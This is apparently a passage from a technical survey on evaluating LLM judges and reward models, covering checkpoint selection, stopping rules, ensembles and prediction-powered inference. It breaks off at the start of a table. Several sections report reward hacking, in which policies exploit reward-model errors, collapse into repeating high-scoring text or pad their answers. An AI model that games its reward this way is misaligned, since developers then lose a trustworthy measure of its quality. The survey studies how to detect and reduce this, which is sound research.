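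Han and Kim's results allow a rough like-for-like comparison with *LLMEval-Fair* of how well judges agree with each other. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reversed two pairs in the human ranking, so they can disagree with each other on at most four, and the tau between them is at least 0.78. Luna reversed 15 pairs, so it must disagree with each of them on at least 13, for a tau of at most 0.28. The best pair of judges therefore agreed about as well as any pair in *LLMEval-Fair*, and the main result to explain is Luna's low agreement with the others.

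Gaps in quality between models affect how well judges do in general, as Gao and colleagues found, but they can't explain why one judge did so much worse than another here, because all five judges ranked the same nine models. Most of the gaps also weren't narrow, since users preferred one model at least 60% of the time on 23 of the 33 pairs they compared.

The task is a more plausible explanation, because each judge in *LLMEval-Fair* received the correct answer along with the model's response, which left less room for differences in taste. The judges still differed in how closely their scores matched those of human experts, with kappa averaging about 0.90 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.50 for the other two. Two judges can therefore produce similar rankings even when one matches the experts much better than the other.

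Similar rankings can still differ near the top. The judges' average scores for their own companies' models differed from the three-judge average by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, a difference Zhang and colleagues call negligible. On the test's 100-point scale, 0.12 is 4 points, about the gap between the first and seventh of the 17 models in the main results. Some of the difference may come from judges being lenient toward all models, which would not affect the order.

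Creative work has no correct answer to give the judge. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 marketing professionals compared ideas from 16 language models for advertising 100 brands. Three LLM judges then compared the same pairs, each using three grading prompts. Their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.04 to 0.63 with the human rankings. The correlation also varied by task. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge and the same grading prompt, it was 0.60 for unconventional campaign ideas and 0.31 for short insights about a brand.

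The models in that study were also very close, which lowers the correlations. If the 11,012 votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about 460 comparisons per type of task. The standard error of its Bradley-Terry strength would then be about 0.09, while the best and worst models were usually less than 0.3 apart. Even a judge that ranked the models in their true order would therefore have had a correlation well below 1 with the human ranking. Choosing the worst model would also have done little harm, because the professionals preferred the best model overall to the worst only 61% of the time.

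Judges in *LLMEval-Fair* probably agreed well mainly because they had the correct answer, but a direct test would give the same judges the same responses with and without that answer.

### What one vote per comparison can establish

Most of the human rankings above rest on one vote per pair of responses. If 70% of users would prefer response A to response B, a judge that always picks the more popular response will agree with a single vote only 70% of the time. A low agreement rate may therefore reflect a poor judge or divided users. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Chatbot Arena team in which voters agreed with twelve LLM judges on only 60.6% of the contests where the judges were unanimous. That rate would be nearly the best possible if users were split 61 to 39 on those contests, but poor if they were split 90 to 10.

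The same uncertainty affects claims about shared errors. Han and Kim's three low-cost judges all disagreed with the vote in 15.8% of the contests where none of them gave a tie, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors had been independent. But if 16% of voters chose the less popular response, three judges who always chose the more popular one would also all disagree with the vote 16% of the time.

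Votes are much more informative when they are pooled to find which model people prefer overall. With about 120 votes per pair of models, the standard error of a win rate is about 4.5 percentage points. That is small enough to detect, more often than not, a 60% preference, but too large to settle a 52% preference. Tau still counts a pair that close as an error if the judge and the votes happen to favor different models.

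More votes of the same kind can't correct a bias that voters share. In the data from Frick and colleagues, people chose the longer response about 60% of the time. The votes alone can't show whether those responses were more useful or only looked more thorough. Developers need other labels if their users need correct answers or have different tastes from the voters.

Several votes on the same pair of responses would show how divided users are. If every pair split 70 to 30, two randomly chosen users would agree 58% of the time, and the best possible judge would agree with a user 70% of the time. If every pair split 90 to 10, two users would agree 82% of the time, and a judge that matched only 61% of votes would clearly be at fault.

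## Choosing a checkpoint or settings from training runs

Checkpoints from one run usually differ less from each other than the finished models that people vote on, and most teams choose among them without human votes. If the run maximised a reward model's score, that model's errors have probably grown during training, so its scores are a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. Published papers use many different rules for choosing a checkpoint and rarely test them against each other.

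### Rules in published runs

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), a study that increased or decreased repetition and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, kept up to ten checkpoints per run and used the final one for its main results. This rule prevents researchers from picking whichever checkpoint suits their argument, but it also keeps any damage from training too long.

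Another common rule is to choose by benchmark score. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights for an extra term in a baseline method and kept the one that scored highest on AlpacaEval 2.0. This is fair to the baseline because the comparison uses its best-scoring weight. A developer who tuned a new method this way and then reported the same benchmark score would overstate the result. If five settings were equally good, the highest score would be 1.16 standard errors too high on average.

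Some settings can be chosen without an evaluator. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the rewards implied by a DPO-trained model to label new preference pairs. The preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each character and searched for the penalty that brought this difference closest to zero. With a penalty of 0.023, the preferred responses were on average 21 characters shorter. This method removes a known bias without a benchmark, but it would also remove any real advantage of longer answers.

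In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) trained small language models with PPO and tracked both the mean and the spread of the rewards. Both rose at first. Then the spread fell sharply because the model had begun to repeat a few high-scoring sentences, although the mean could still rise. They kept a checkpoint from before this fall that had a high mean. For DPO, they repeatedly sampled new pairs of responses from the model and kept the checkpoint with the largest gap between the average rewards of preferred and rejected responses. That gap also shrinks when all the responses become alike.

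Cha and Cho show these patterns in training curves but do not compare the chosen checkpoints with the ones another rule would have picked. Their reward was artificial, based on the probabilities of another language model. Every response also began from the same prompt, "The". With many prompts, a developer should measure the spread of rewards within each prompt. If 74% of the variance lay between prompts, as in Landesberg's data, a model that always gave the same response to a given prompt could lower the overall standard deviation by only 14%. A smaller spread can also be a good sign, because a model that has learned to answer a question correctly every time will get nearly the same reward for each answer.

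A large reward gap between preferred and rejected responses can also be misleading. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for simulated customer-service tasks, using 16 combinations of DPO settings. A response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The paper gives figures for three of the 16 combinations.

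| Configuration | Reward of preferred responses | Gap to rejected responses | Accuracy on pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (deployed) | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Highest average task score |
| Same settings, 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate, lower β | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Forgot airline and retail skills |

A developer who chose by the gap or by accuracy would have kept the third configuration. Its gap was large because the rejected responses had become much less likely, but the preferred ones had become less likely too. By Tang's definition, the preferred responses' reward of −1.16 means that their probability had fallen to a geometric average of about 31% of its original value. Tang therefore recommends checking that this reward stays positive. The conflict with Cha and Cho's rule probably arises because Tang used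 a fixed set of 161 pairs. The gap closes when the pairs are new samples from a collapsing model, because the two responses become similar, but it can keep widening on fixed pairs.

Tang's evidence for the rule is weak. Tang used the same 375 tasks to create the training pairs, choose the configuration and run the final test, on which the average score rose from 0.338 to 0.355. If random noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 16 configurations would appear to gain about 0.018 even if none had improved the model. A negative reward also doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, since it may have moved to other responses that are just as good.

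*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses the checkpoint where training has raised the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in the largest share of held-out pairs. A pair counts even if both responses have become less likely, so this rule could miss the problem Tang found.

### The training reward on new prompts

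Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, set their rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance. They trained language models to understand implied meaning, with an earlier copy of the same model judging whether each answer was correct. They saved a checkpoint at every training step and used the same judge to score each one on up to 600 questions that appeared in neither training nor the final benchmarks. They chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, or the later one if there was a tie.

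The new questions protect against choosing a checkpoint that has memorised its training questions, but not against the judge's errors. In a check of 100 answers, the judge agreed with the human consensus 80% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted 11 of the 52 answers that people considered wrong. If training teaches the model to give more such answers, the judge will reward them during training and again during selection.

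The chosen checkpoints did well on outside tests. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chosen checkpoint averaged 5.5 percentage points higher accuracy than the original model on three benchmarks. This shows that the training worked, but Park and colleagues did not report results for the last checkpoint or for one chosen by a different judge.

### Five rules on the same checkpoints

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared five rules for choosing a checkpoint. They trained three language models of up to about 1 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, with three random seeds each. They saved ten checkpoints per run and applied all five rules to the same ten.

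The paper's own rule scores each checkpoint using the 100 training steps before it. It averages the reward on the few per cent of questions where the model was least certain, measured by the average negative log-probability of its answers. Training already records these figures, so the rule needs no new responses. The table averages the published results over all nine combinations of model and training set.

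| Rule | MATH-500 | Minerva and OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest recent training reward | 38.3 | 7.9 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Highest reward on validation questions | 38.2 | 7.9 | 19.8 | 18.5 |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6 | 8.4 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Highest reward on the best-answered questions | 38.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| Highest reward on the most uncertain questions | 39.1 | 8.6 | 23.1 | 19.9 |

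The first four rules differ by only 0.3 points overall. Choosing by validation questions takes extra computation for every checkpoint but did no better than keeping the last one. The uncertainty rule leads by 1.2 points, but the researchers chose its percentage of questions by accuracy on MATH-500, which is also one of the tests. Most of the rest of its lead comes from AMC 2023, which has at most 50 problems, so each problem counts for at least 2 points. On the other two tests it leads the last checkpoint by 0.2 points.

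These results give some reason to expect that the choice of selection rule makes little difference, at least on average. But the experiment used rewards and tests for maths answers, which are easy to check, and did not compare preference reward models, whose errors a policy can learn to exploit.

### Choosing where alignment starts

Preference training usually starts from a checkpoint of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In DPO, this checkpoint is also the reference for measuring how far the policy has moved. Practitioners commonly choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the one that best predicts held-out example answers.

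According to Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, that checkpoint is often a poor start for preference training, because imitating good answers is a different skill from telling better answers from worse ones. Their method, RewardRank, estimates how well each checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective, without further training. With the widely used Zephyr training recipe, starting from the checkpoint it chose raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% relative to the baselines, which would take a win rate of 10%, for example, to about 17%. This is the largest gain reported, so a typical one may be much smaller.

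*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* studies the same choice when the next step is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. High scores after fine-tuning did not reliably predict high scores after reinforcement learning. In some cases, reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned model with improved scores gave substantially worse results than reinforcement learning directly on the base model. Two better predictors were loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k for large k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

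Held-out loss was therefore a useful guide in one study and a poor one in the other. The difference may come from the next stage of training. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so it benefits from a model that assigns some probability to many different answers. DPO is given both responses in advance and trains the model to separate them. A developer should choose the starting checkpoint with a measure suited to the next stage, and could test the choice by running short versions of that stage from two or three candidates.

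### When to stop a run

A stopping rule chooses a checkpoint during training. One approach looks for signs of overoptimisation in the responses. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model whose internal representation keeps mainly the information relevant to preference. In this representation, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model were consistently far from the fine-tuned model's responses, across four language models and 15 datasets.

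Their warning signal is the share of the policy's responses that are statistical outliers, such as those with a p-value below 0.01. If the distances follow the assumed distribution, about 1% of responses will be outliers even before training, so a developer would watch for a rise above that level. The signal needs no human labels, but it measures only whether responses are unusual, not whether they are bad. It could miss a fault that was already common before training, such as proxy B's high score for the worst and most frequent response in Wahi's example.

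Another approach uses an evaluation that plays no part in training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run when its score on that evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint so far. The paper tests this rule only in simulation. In the main test, 60% of the simulated RLHF runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the others kept improving.

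| Stopping rule (simulated) | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in outside evaluation | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

Simulated training loss was a poor signal of decline because it levelled off in both healthy and declining runs. The outside evaluation became less reliable as noise increased. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with true declines of 0.10 to 0.30, the stopping rule caught 69.6% of declining runs but also stopped 14.0% of healthy ones. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

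Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training curves are idealised and that the rule still needs testing on records of real runs. The rule may work poorly on a run whose quality stays flat for a long time. If the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. Over six evaluations, the rule would stop such a run about 52% of the time. Stopping does little harm if the run has finished improving, but a great deal if it would have improved again later. The simulation also treats the outside evaluation as a measure of true quality. If a second reward model provides that evaluation and shares the first one's faults, its score may never fall.

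### What changing the selecting reward model would probably do

None of these studies changed only the reward model choosing among a fixed set of checkpoints and then had people judge the choices, so the likely result has to be inferred from other designs. Since neighbouring checkpoints differ little, a new reward model should often pick a different one, usually with a small loss in quality. Nguyen and colleagues found similar averages under four simple rules, which fits this expectation.

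Tang's results show that choosing the wrong checkpoint can also make a large difference. Fifty more training steps with the same settings ruined performance on the banking tasks. A selector that misses such a collapse does much more harm than one that confuses two good checkpoints.

### An invented example with five checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains a policy with reward model A and saves five checkpoints. A and two other reward models, B and C, then score the same responses from each checkpoint. The figures are invented. Each cell gives a checkpoint's average score, with its loss in brackets. The loss is the best score in that column minus the checkpoint's score.

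| Checkpoint | Model A | Model B | Model C | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (0.57) | 0 (0.45) | 0 (0.46) | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.30 (0.27) | 0.28 (0.17) | 0.25 (0.21) | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.48 (0.09) | 0.45 (0) | 0.41 (0.05) | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.55 (0.02) | 0.44 (0.01) | 0.46 (0) | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.57 (0) | 0.38 (0.07) | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.07 |

Reward model A ranks checkpoint 5 first, B ranks checkpoint 3 first, and C ranks checkpoint 4 first, so the choice is highly sensitive to the reward model in the first sense of "sensitive". But whichever model is right, checkpoint 4 is at most 0.02 worse than the best checkpoint, while checkpoint 5 could be 0.07 worse and checkpoint 3 could be 0.09 worse. A developer with no reason to trust one model over the others should keep checkpoint 4.

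### Building a sensitivity report

The same scores can supply a short sensitivity report, with no further training. It needs four parts.

**Scores on a common scale.** The losses are comparable only if the three reward models' scores are in the same units. One way to put them in the same units is to take each reward model's scores, subtract its average score for the first checkpoint on the same prompts, and divide by the typical standard deviation of its scores for the first checkpoint's responses to a single prompt. If the scores in the table are in these units and are normally distributed with the same spread, a loss of 0.02 means that the reward model would score the best checkpoint's response above checkpoint 4's about 50.6% of the time. For a loss of 0.09, the figure is 52.5%. The scale can change the decision. If the developer left model B's scores ten times larger, checkpoint 4's largest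 loss would be 0.10, and checkpoint 3 would seem safer because its largest loss would be 0.09.

**Winner frequency under resampled prompts.** The developer draws a new set of prompts at random from the original set, with replacement, and finds the winner again. Each prompt keeps its scores for all five checkpoints, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel when the checkpoints are compared. After a few thousand repetitions, how often each checkpoint wins shows whether noise could explain a lead. With 2,500 prompts and one response to each, the averages would have standard errors of about 0.02 if the noise were independent, and the results would be roughly as follows.

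| Winner | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3 | Under 1% | 64% | 4% |
| Checkpoint 4 | 24% | 36% | 95% |
| Checkpoint 5 | 76% | Under 1% | 1% |

For both reward models A and B, the top checkpoint is uncertain and checkpoint 4 is the runner-up. With 100 times as many prompts, each model's top checkpoint would come first almost every time. The disagreement would then come entirely from differences between the reward models, but the losses would be no larger than before.

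Kendall's tau between reward models is 0.4 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.8 for B and C. These figures make the models seem more alike than they are, because seven of the ten pairs include checkpoint 1 or 2, which all three models rank low. A and B rank the three leading checkpoints in exactly opposite orders, a tau of −1. The report should therefore include tau for the leading checkpoints as well as for the full set.

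The choice should be based on the table of losses, which shows how much is lost by using one reward model if another is right. Tau and the winner frequencies help explain why the reward models disagree.

### Why the selector should differ from the training reward model

Model A's score rises at every checkpoint in the example, as expected, since training maximised that score. It would also rise if the policy began to exploit A's errors after checkpoint 4. Only B's and C's scores fall at checkpoint 5. A developer who selected with A would usually keep the last checkpoint, so the selection would add little information.

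B and C are useful to the extent that their errors differ from A's, so their base models and preference data should preferably be different from A's. If both score checkpoint 5 below checkpoint 4, that is evidence against A, but it isn't conclusive, because both might undervalue something that people want and that the policy has correctly learned from A.

If the true reward were a weighted average of the three models' scores, checkpoint 4's regret could not exceed 0.02, its largest loss in the table. But the true reward may not be such an average. For example, all three models might reward length, and the answers might grow longer throughout the run until people find them tedious. The true values of the five checkpoints might then be 0, 0.24, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.05. Checkpoint 3 would be the best choice, and checkpoint 4 would have a regret of 0.11, more than five times its largest loss in the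 table. The three models' scores would be the same as before, so only judgements from people, or from another source without the shared bias, could reveal the mistake.

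## Averaging reward models and adding human labels

The simplest way to combine several reward models is to average their scores. In the invented example with five checkpoints, the average of A, B and C ranks checkpoint 4 first, which matches the choice from the table of losses. Averaging reduces errors that differ between reward models, but not errors they share, such as a bias towards length.

### What averaging removes

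Suppose n reward models are equally accurate, each has an error with variance σ_e², and the errors of any two have correlation c. The error of their average then has variance

σ_e² × (c + (1 − c)/n).

Adding reward models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The table uses the normal model to show how this affects regret when choosing among ten candidates with reward models that each correlate at 0.8 with true quality. Regret is in standard deviations of true quality.

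| Reward models averaged | Regret, independent errors | Regret, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 |

An average of reward models can also be worse than the best model in it. If two reward models have independent errors, their average beats the better model only when the worse model's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better model's. A developer who knew which model was worse could drop it or give it less weight, but identifying it requires human labels.

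### Training on an average

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy trained on averaged scores. They treat the reward models as random draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs of the same recipe. As the number of reward models n grows, the average score approaches the mean of that distribution, and the typical gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their bound on the effect of swapping one reward model for another applies to this gap, so the policy's true reward converges at the same rate to that of a policy trained on the mean. That policy is as good as one trained on the true reward if the mean equals the true reward, but it will write answers that are too long if the recipe tends to overrate long answers.

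The paper supports this with a proof but did not test an ensemble. Two experiments from 2023 fit it well. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design and combined their proxies cautiously, either taking the lowest score from any proxy or subtracting a penalty where the proxies disagreed. This nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling and reduced it in PPO. However, the gold model labelled the proxies' training data, so the simulation left out any bias that real preference data would have given all the proxies.

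*Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles of reward models beat single ones, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds. They still did not eliminate reward hacking, because every member gave high scores to some of the same faulty responses. Coste and colleagues proposed UWO, which penalizes disagreement among ensemble members, but it did worse than ordinary training on all four policies in a later comparison by Ono and colleagues.

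Another approach estimates the errors of several imperfect measures from how the measures agree with each other. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does this with no human labels, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The method assumes that the measures' errors are independent after accounting for observed features of each task, such as difficulty. Released reward models may well break this assumption, since the ten that Christian and colleagues tested agreed with each other far more than they would if their errors were independent.

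### Correcting a proxy with a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. To estimate the average human score of one model's responses, a developer would take three steps:

1. Score N of the model's responses with the proxy and average the scores.
2. Draw a separate random sample of n responses from the same model, have people score them, score them with the proxy too, and average the human score minus the proxy score.
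3. Add the two averages.

The average difference between human and proxy scores on the labelled sample estimates the correction needed for the proxy's bias on this model. Adding it to the proxy's average over the large set gives an estimate that is right on average, however biased the proxy is. For example, if the proxy averages 0.50 over the large set, and on the labelled sample people average 0.30 and the proxy averages 0.55, the estimate is 0.50 + (0.30 − 0.55) = 0.25.

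Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate. With Y for the human score and F for the proxy score, it is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

A large N makes the first term small. The second term is small only if the proxy follows the human scores closely, and a poor proxy can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. In a test on deforestation in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a deliberately weak predictor raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 35 to 40. In another test, on protein data with only 1,000 unlabelled cases, the number rose from 652 to 869.

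The tuned version avoids this by giving the proxy a weight λ:

estimate = (human average on n) + λ × (proxy average on N − proxy average on n).

This form also shows how the method works. In the example, the labelled responses scored 0.05 higher on the proxy than the large set did, so they were probably better than usual, and the formula lowers the human average to allow for that. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. The variance is smallest when

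λ = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(F)),

and it is then

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and ρ is the correlation between human and proxy scores. With this λ the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. In practice the developer has to estimate λ from the data, which costs a little precision.

Suppose we have 200 human labels and 10,000 further proxy scores, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6. The labels alone give a standard error of 1/√200 = 0.071. The factor in brackets is 1 − 0.36 × 10,000/10,200 = 0.647, so the tuned estimate has a standard error of √(0.647/200) = 0.057. Without the proxy scores, we would need 200/0.647, or about 309, human labels to be as precise.

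Without tuning, the standard error would be 0.064 if the proxy's scores also had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.116 if they had a standard deviation of 2. Since a reward model's scale is arbitrary, a developer should always use the tuned version.

Most of the benefit comes from the first proxy scores. The 200 human labels would be worth 286 with 1,000 proxy scores instead of 10,000, and 313 with an unlimited number. At Lambert's prices of about $1 for a human label and just under a cent for one from a language model, the first 1,000 scores would save about $86 of human labels for less than $10. The next 9,000 could cost almost $90 and save only $23. Running a scalar reward model on the developer's own hardware would make the extra scores much cheaper.

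### Deciding whether a gap is resolved

To compare two checkpoints, a developer should apply the formula to the differences between their scores. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts. People score both responses to 200 of these prompts, and the proxy scores both responses to those 200 and to the other 10,000. For each prompt, Y is now the first checkpoint's human score minus the second's, and F is the same difference in proxy scores.

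If these differences have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6, the standard error is again 0.057, and a 95% interval extends 0.11 either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to distinguish a measured lead of 0.15 from zero, but not a lead of 0.04, whose interval runs from −0.07 to 0.15. Even in the second case, the regret from choosing the apparent leader is probably no more than 0.07. If a loss of that size wouldn't matter to users, the developer doesn't need more labels.

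The relevant correlation is the one between differences, not the overall correlation across prompts. For Landesberg's GPT-5 judge, 200 human labels plus 10,000 judge scores would seem to be worth 255 labels based on the overall correlation of 0.47, but only 215 based on the within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

Small gaps take many human labels to detect, even with a good proxy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05, a developer would need labels on about 3,140 prompts without a proxy, or about 2,010 with unlimited proxy scores that correlate at 0.6 with the human labels. Comparing more checkpoints also raises the lead needed to choose one. Five checkpoints form ten pairs, so to keep the overall risk of a false conclusion near 5%, the leader should be ahead by about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2, which is a lead of 0.16 in the example.

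### A limit on what a judge can save

Human labels matter most when the models being compared are better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case with questions that have two possible answers. If every candidate is right wherever the judge is right, and each also corrects some of the judge's mistakes, the judge marks those corrections as errors and ranks the candidates in reverse order of accuracy.

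Correcting the judge with human labels solves this problem, but the savings in labels are limited. For scores that are either 0 or 1, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many judge scores it uses. The tuned estimate approaches this limit as N grows. Dorner and colleagues also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, n labels are worth at most 2n, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

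High agreement does not help more, as a numerical example shows. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, the saving depends on which ten answers the judge gets wrong.

| The judge's ten errors | ρ² | Value of 200 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects ten correct answers | 0.44 | 360 |
| Rejects five correct answers and accepts five wrong ones | 0.20 | 249 |
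| Accepts all ten wrong answers | 0 | 200 |

The last judge accepts everything, so its verdicts contain no information. The middle judge's errors cancel, so it has no overall bias, but a developer can't know that without labels and gains little from its scores.

The proof assumes that the developer labels a random sample of the model's responses and knows nothing in advance about the judge's bias, which can differ from model to model. The limit of two also assumes that the judge is no better at grading than the model is at the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Savings could therefore be larger on tasks that are much easier to check than to do.

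Dorner and colleagues also used real data to calculate the best possible gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below two except when the strongest judges of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with expert preferences, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for stronger ones.

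When two similar checkpoints are compared, the score is 1 if a person prefers the first one's response and 0 otherwise, and its average is close to 50%. Any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold, but the limit of n/(1 − ρ²) still applies. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice its agreement rate minus 1. Making the labels as informative as twice as many would then take 85% agreement with individual votes. Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, agreed with 66.6% of votes, which would make 200 votes as informative as about 225.

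### Choosing which responses to label

Labeling prompts at random wastes labels on those where the candidates do equally well. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) introduces Select-LLM, which instead picks prompts where the candidates most likely to be the best disagree. It starts by giving every candidate the same probability of being the best. It then finds the prompt on which the likeliest candidates' responses are least similar, requests the correct answer, and raises the probability of candidates whose responses were close to it. It repeats these steps until the labels run out.

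Select-LLM was tested on 23 datasets, each with 8 to 31 candidate models, using 200 to 1,000 prompts per simulated run. To find the best candidate in every run, it needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative.

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to prompts that arrive one at a time, so the method must decide immediately whether to request a label for each one. It is more likely to request a label when the responses differ and when the best candidate is still uncertain. The table shows how many labels it needed to find the best candidate every time on six of the paper's ten datasets.

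| Dataset | Candidates | Prompts | Labels needed | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that may have no answer (SQuAD v2) | 5 | 5,000 | 850 | 3,000 |
| Calculus | 5 | 500 | 75 | 190 |
| Medical calculations | 9 | 750 | 585 | 735 |
| MT-Bench | 6 | 78 | 56 | 72 |
| Long answers | 54 | 600 | 505 | 580 |
| Grammar correction | 5 | 2,000 | 1,480 | 1,490 |

The savings ranged from less than 1% to 72%, and on four of these datasets the method needed labels for most of the prompts. It needed some of these labels because it had to find the single best candidate. The six candidates on MT-Bench had average scores between 0.76 and 0.79, so choosing the wrong one would have done little harm.

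In both studies the label is a reference answer, and a program measures how closely each candidate's response matches it. One label is therefore enough to score every candidate. A person's preference between two responses doesn't directly show how a third compares, so these savings may not carry over to human preferences.

Two experiments in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest how large the difference can be. The first compared four combinations of model and prompt on identifying the intent behind 385 banking queries. All four gave the same answer to 338 of them, so labeling those queries could not affect the comparison. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took an average of 222 labels with random sampling, 28 when sampling only the other 47 queries, and 24 with a more adaptive rule. The second experiment used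 human preferences between pairs of MT-Bench responses, and using proxy scores to plan which labels to buy reduced the cost by only 3.06% compared with planning from the labels alone.

Open-ended responses are rarely identical, which probably explains part of the contrast. Neighbouring checkpoints may be an exception. If two of them give identical responses to a prompt, the developer can count that as a tie without collecting a human label.

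### Correcting for selective labelling

A developer who labels some kinds of response more often than others has to correct for it. Suppose two reward models disagree about a new checkpoint on 200 of 1,000 prompts. People score the new checkpoint 0.3 below the old one on those prompts and 0.1 above it on the other 800, so it is better by 0.02 on average. If the developer labels 100 of the 200 and 80 of the 800, the plain average of the 180 labels is −0.12, which wrongly favours the old checkpoint.

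To correct the average, the developer divides each label by the probability of requesting it. Labels from the first group then count twice and those from the second group ten times, which gives the correct average of 0.02. Ao and colleagues combine this weighting with the proxy correction and require every response to have at least a small, known chance of a label. Without that minimum, errors in a group that nobody checks would go undetected. Select-LLM always chooses the prompt estimated to be most informative, so its labels can help find a winner but don't give an unbiased estimate of the winner's lead.

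Ordinary confidence intervals also fail if the developer keeps adding labels until a lead looks significant. Ao and colleagues construct wider intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks them, but the extra width can delay a decision. In a simulated test with four candidates, the intervals stayed valid in all 1,000 runs, but none of the runs had produced a winner after 2,000 rounds.

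### Learning which model is best during use

Sometimes a developer collects true feedback while serving users, so users get worse responses whenever it tries a worse model. In the standard version of this problem, called a multi-armed bandit, the developer picks one option per round and sees its reward. Cumulative regret is the total reward lost compared with always using the best option.

Earlier research on bandits with approximate rewards often assumed that the approximation was unbiased or that its bias was known or limited. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji et al., 2025) drops this assumption. If proxy and true rewards are jointly normal, its algorithm provably reduces cumulative regret whenever the two are correlated, even if the proxy's averages rank the options in the wrong order. The algorithm uses the proxy to cancel noise in the true rewards,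 much as prediction-powered inference does. An uncorrelated proxy gives no benefit, because its averages can't be relied on to be right.

True rewards are still needed. Ao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the best option from proxy scores alone if the proxy's bias may differ between options. For any set of proxy scores, there are two sets of true rewards that fit the scores equally well but have different best options.

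### Where the labels have to come from

The correction is valid for a candidate only if the labelled responses came from that candidate. Teams often have human labels on an older model's responses and may want to reuse them. In an invented example, the proxy overrates the older model by 0.08, an early checkpoint by 0.10, and a late checkpoint, which has learned to exploit the proxy, by 0.30.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
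|---|---|---|
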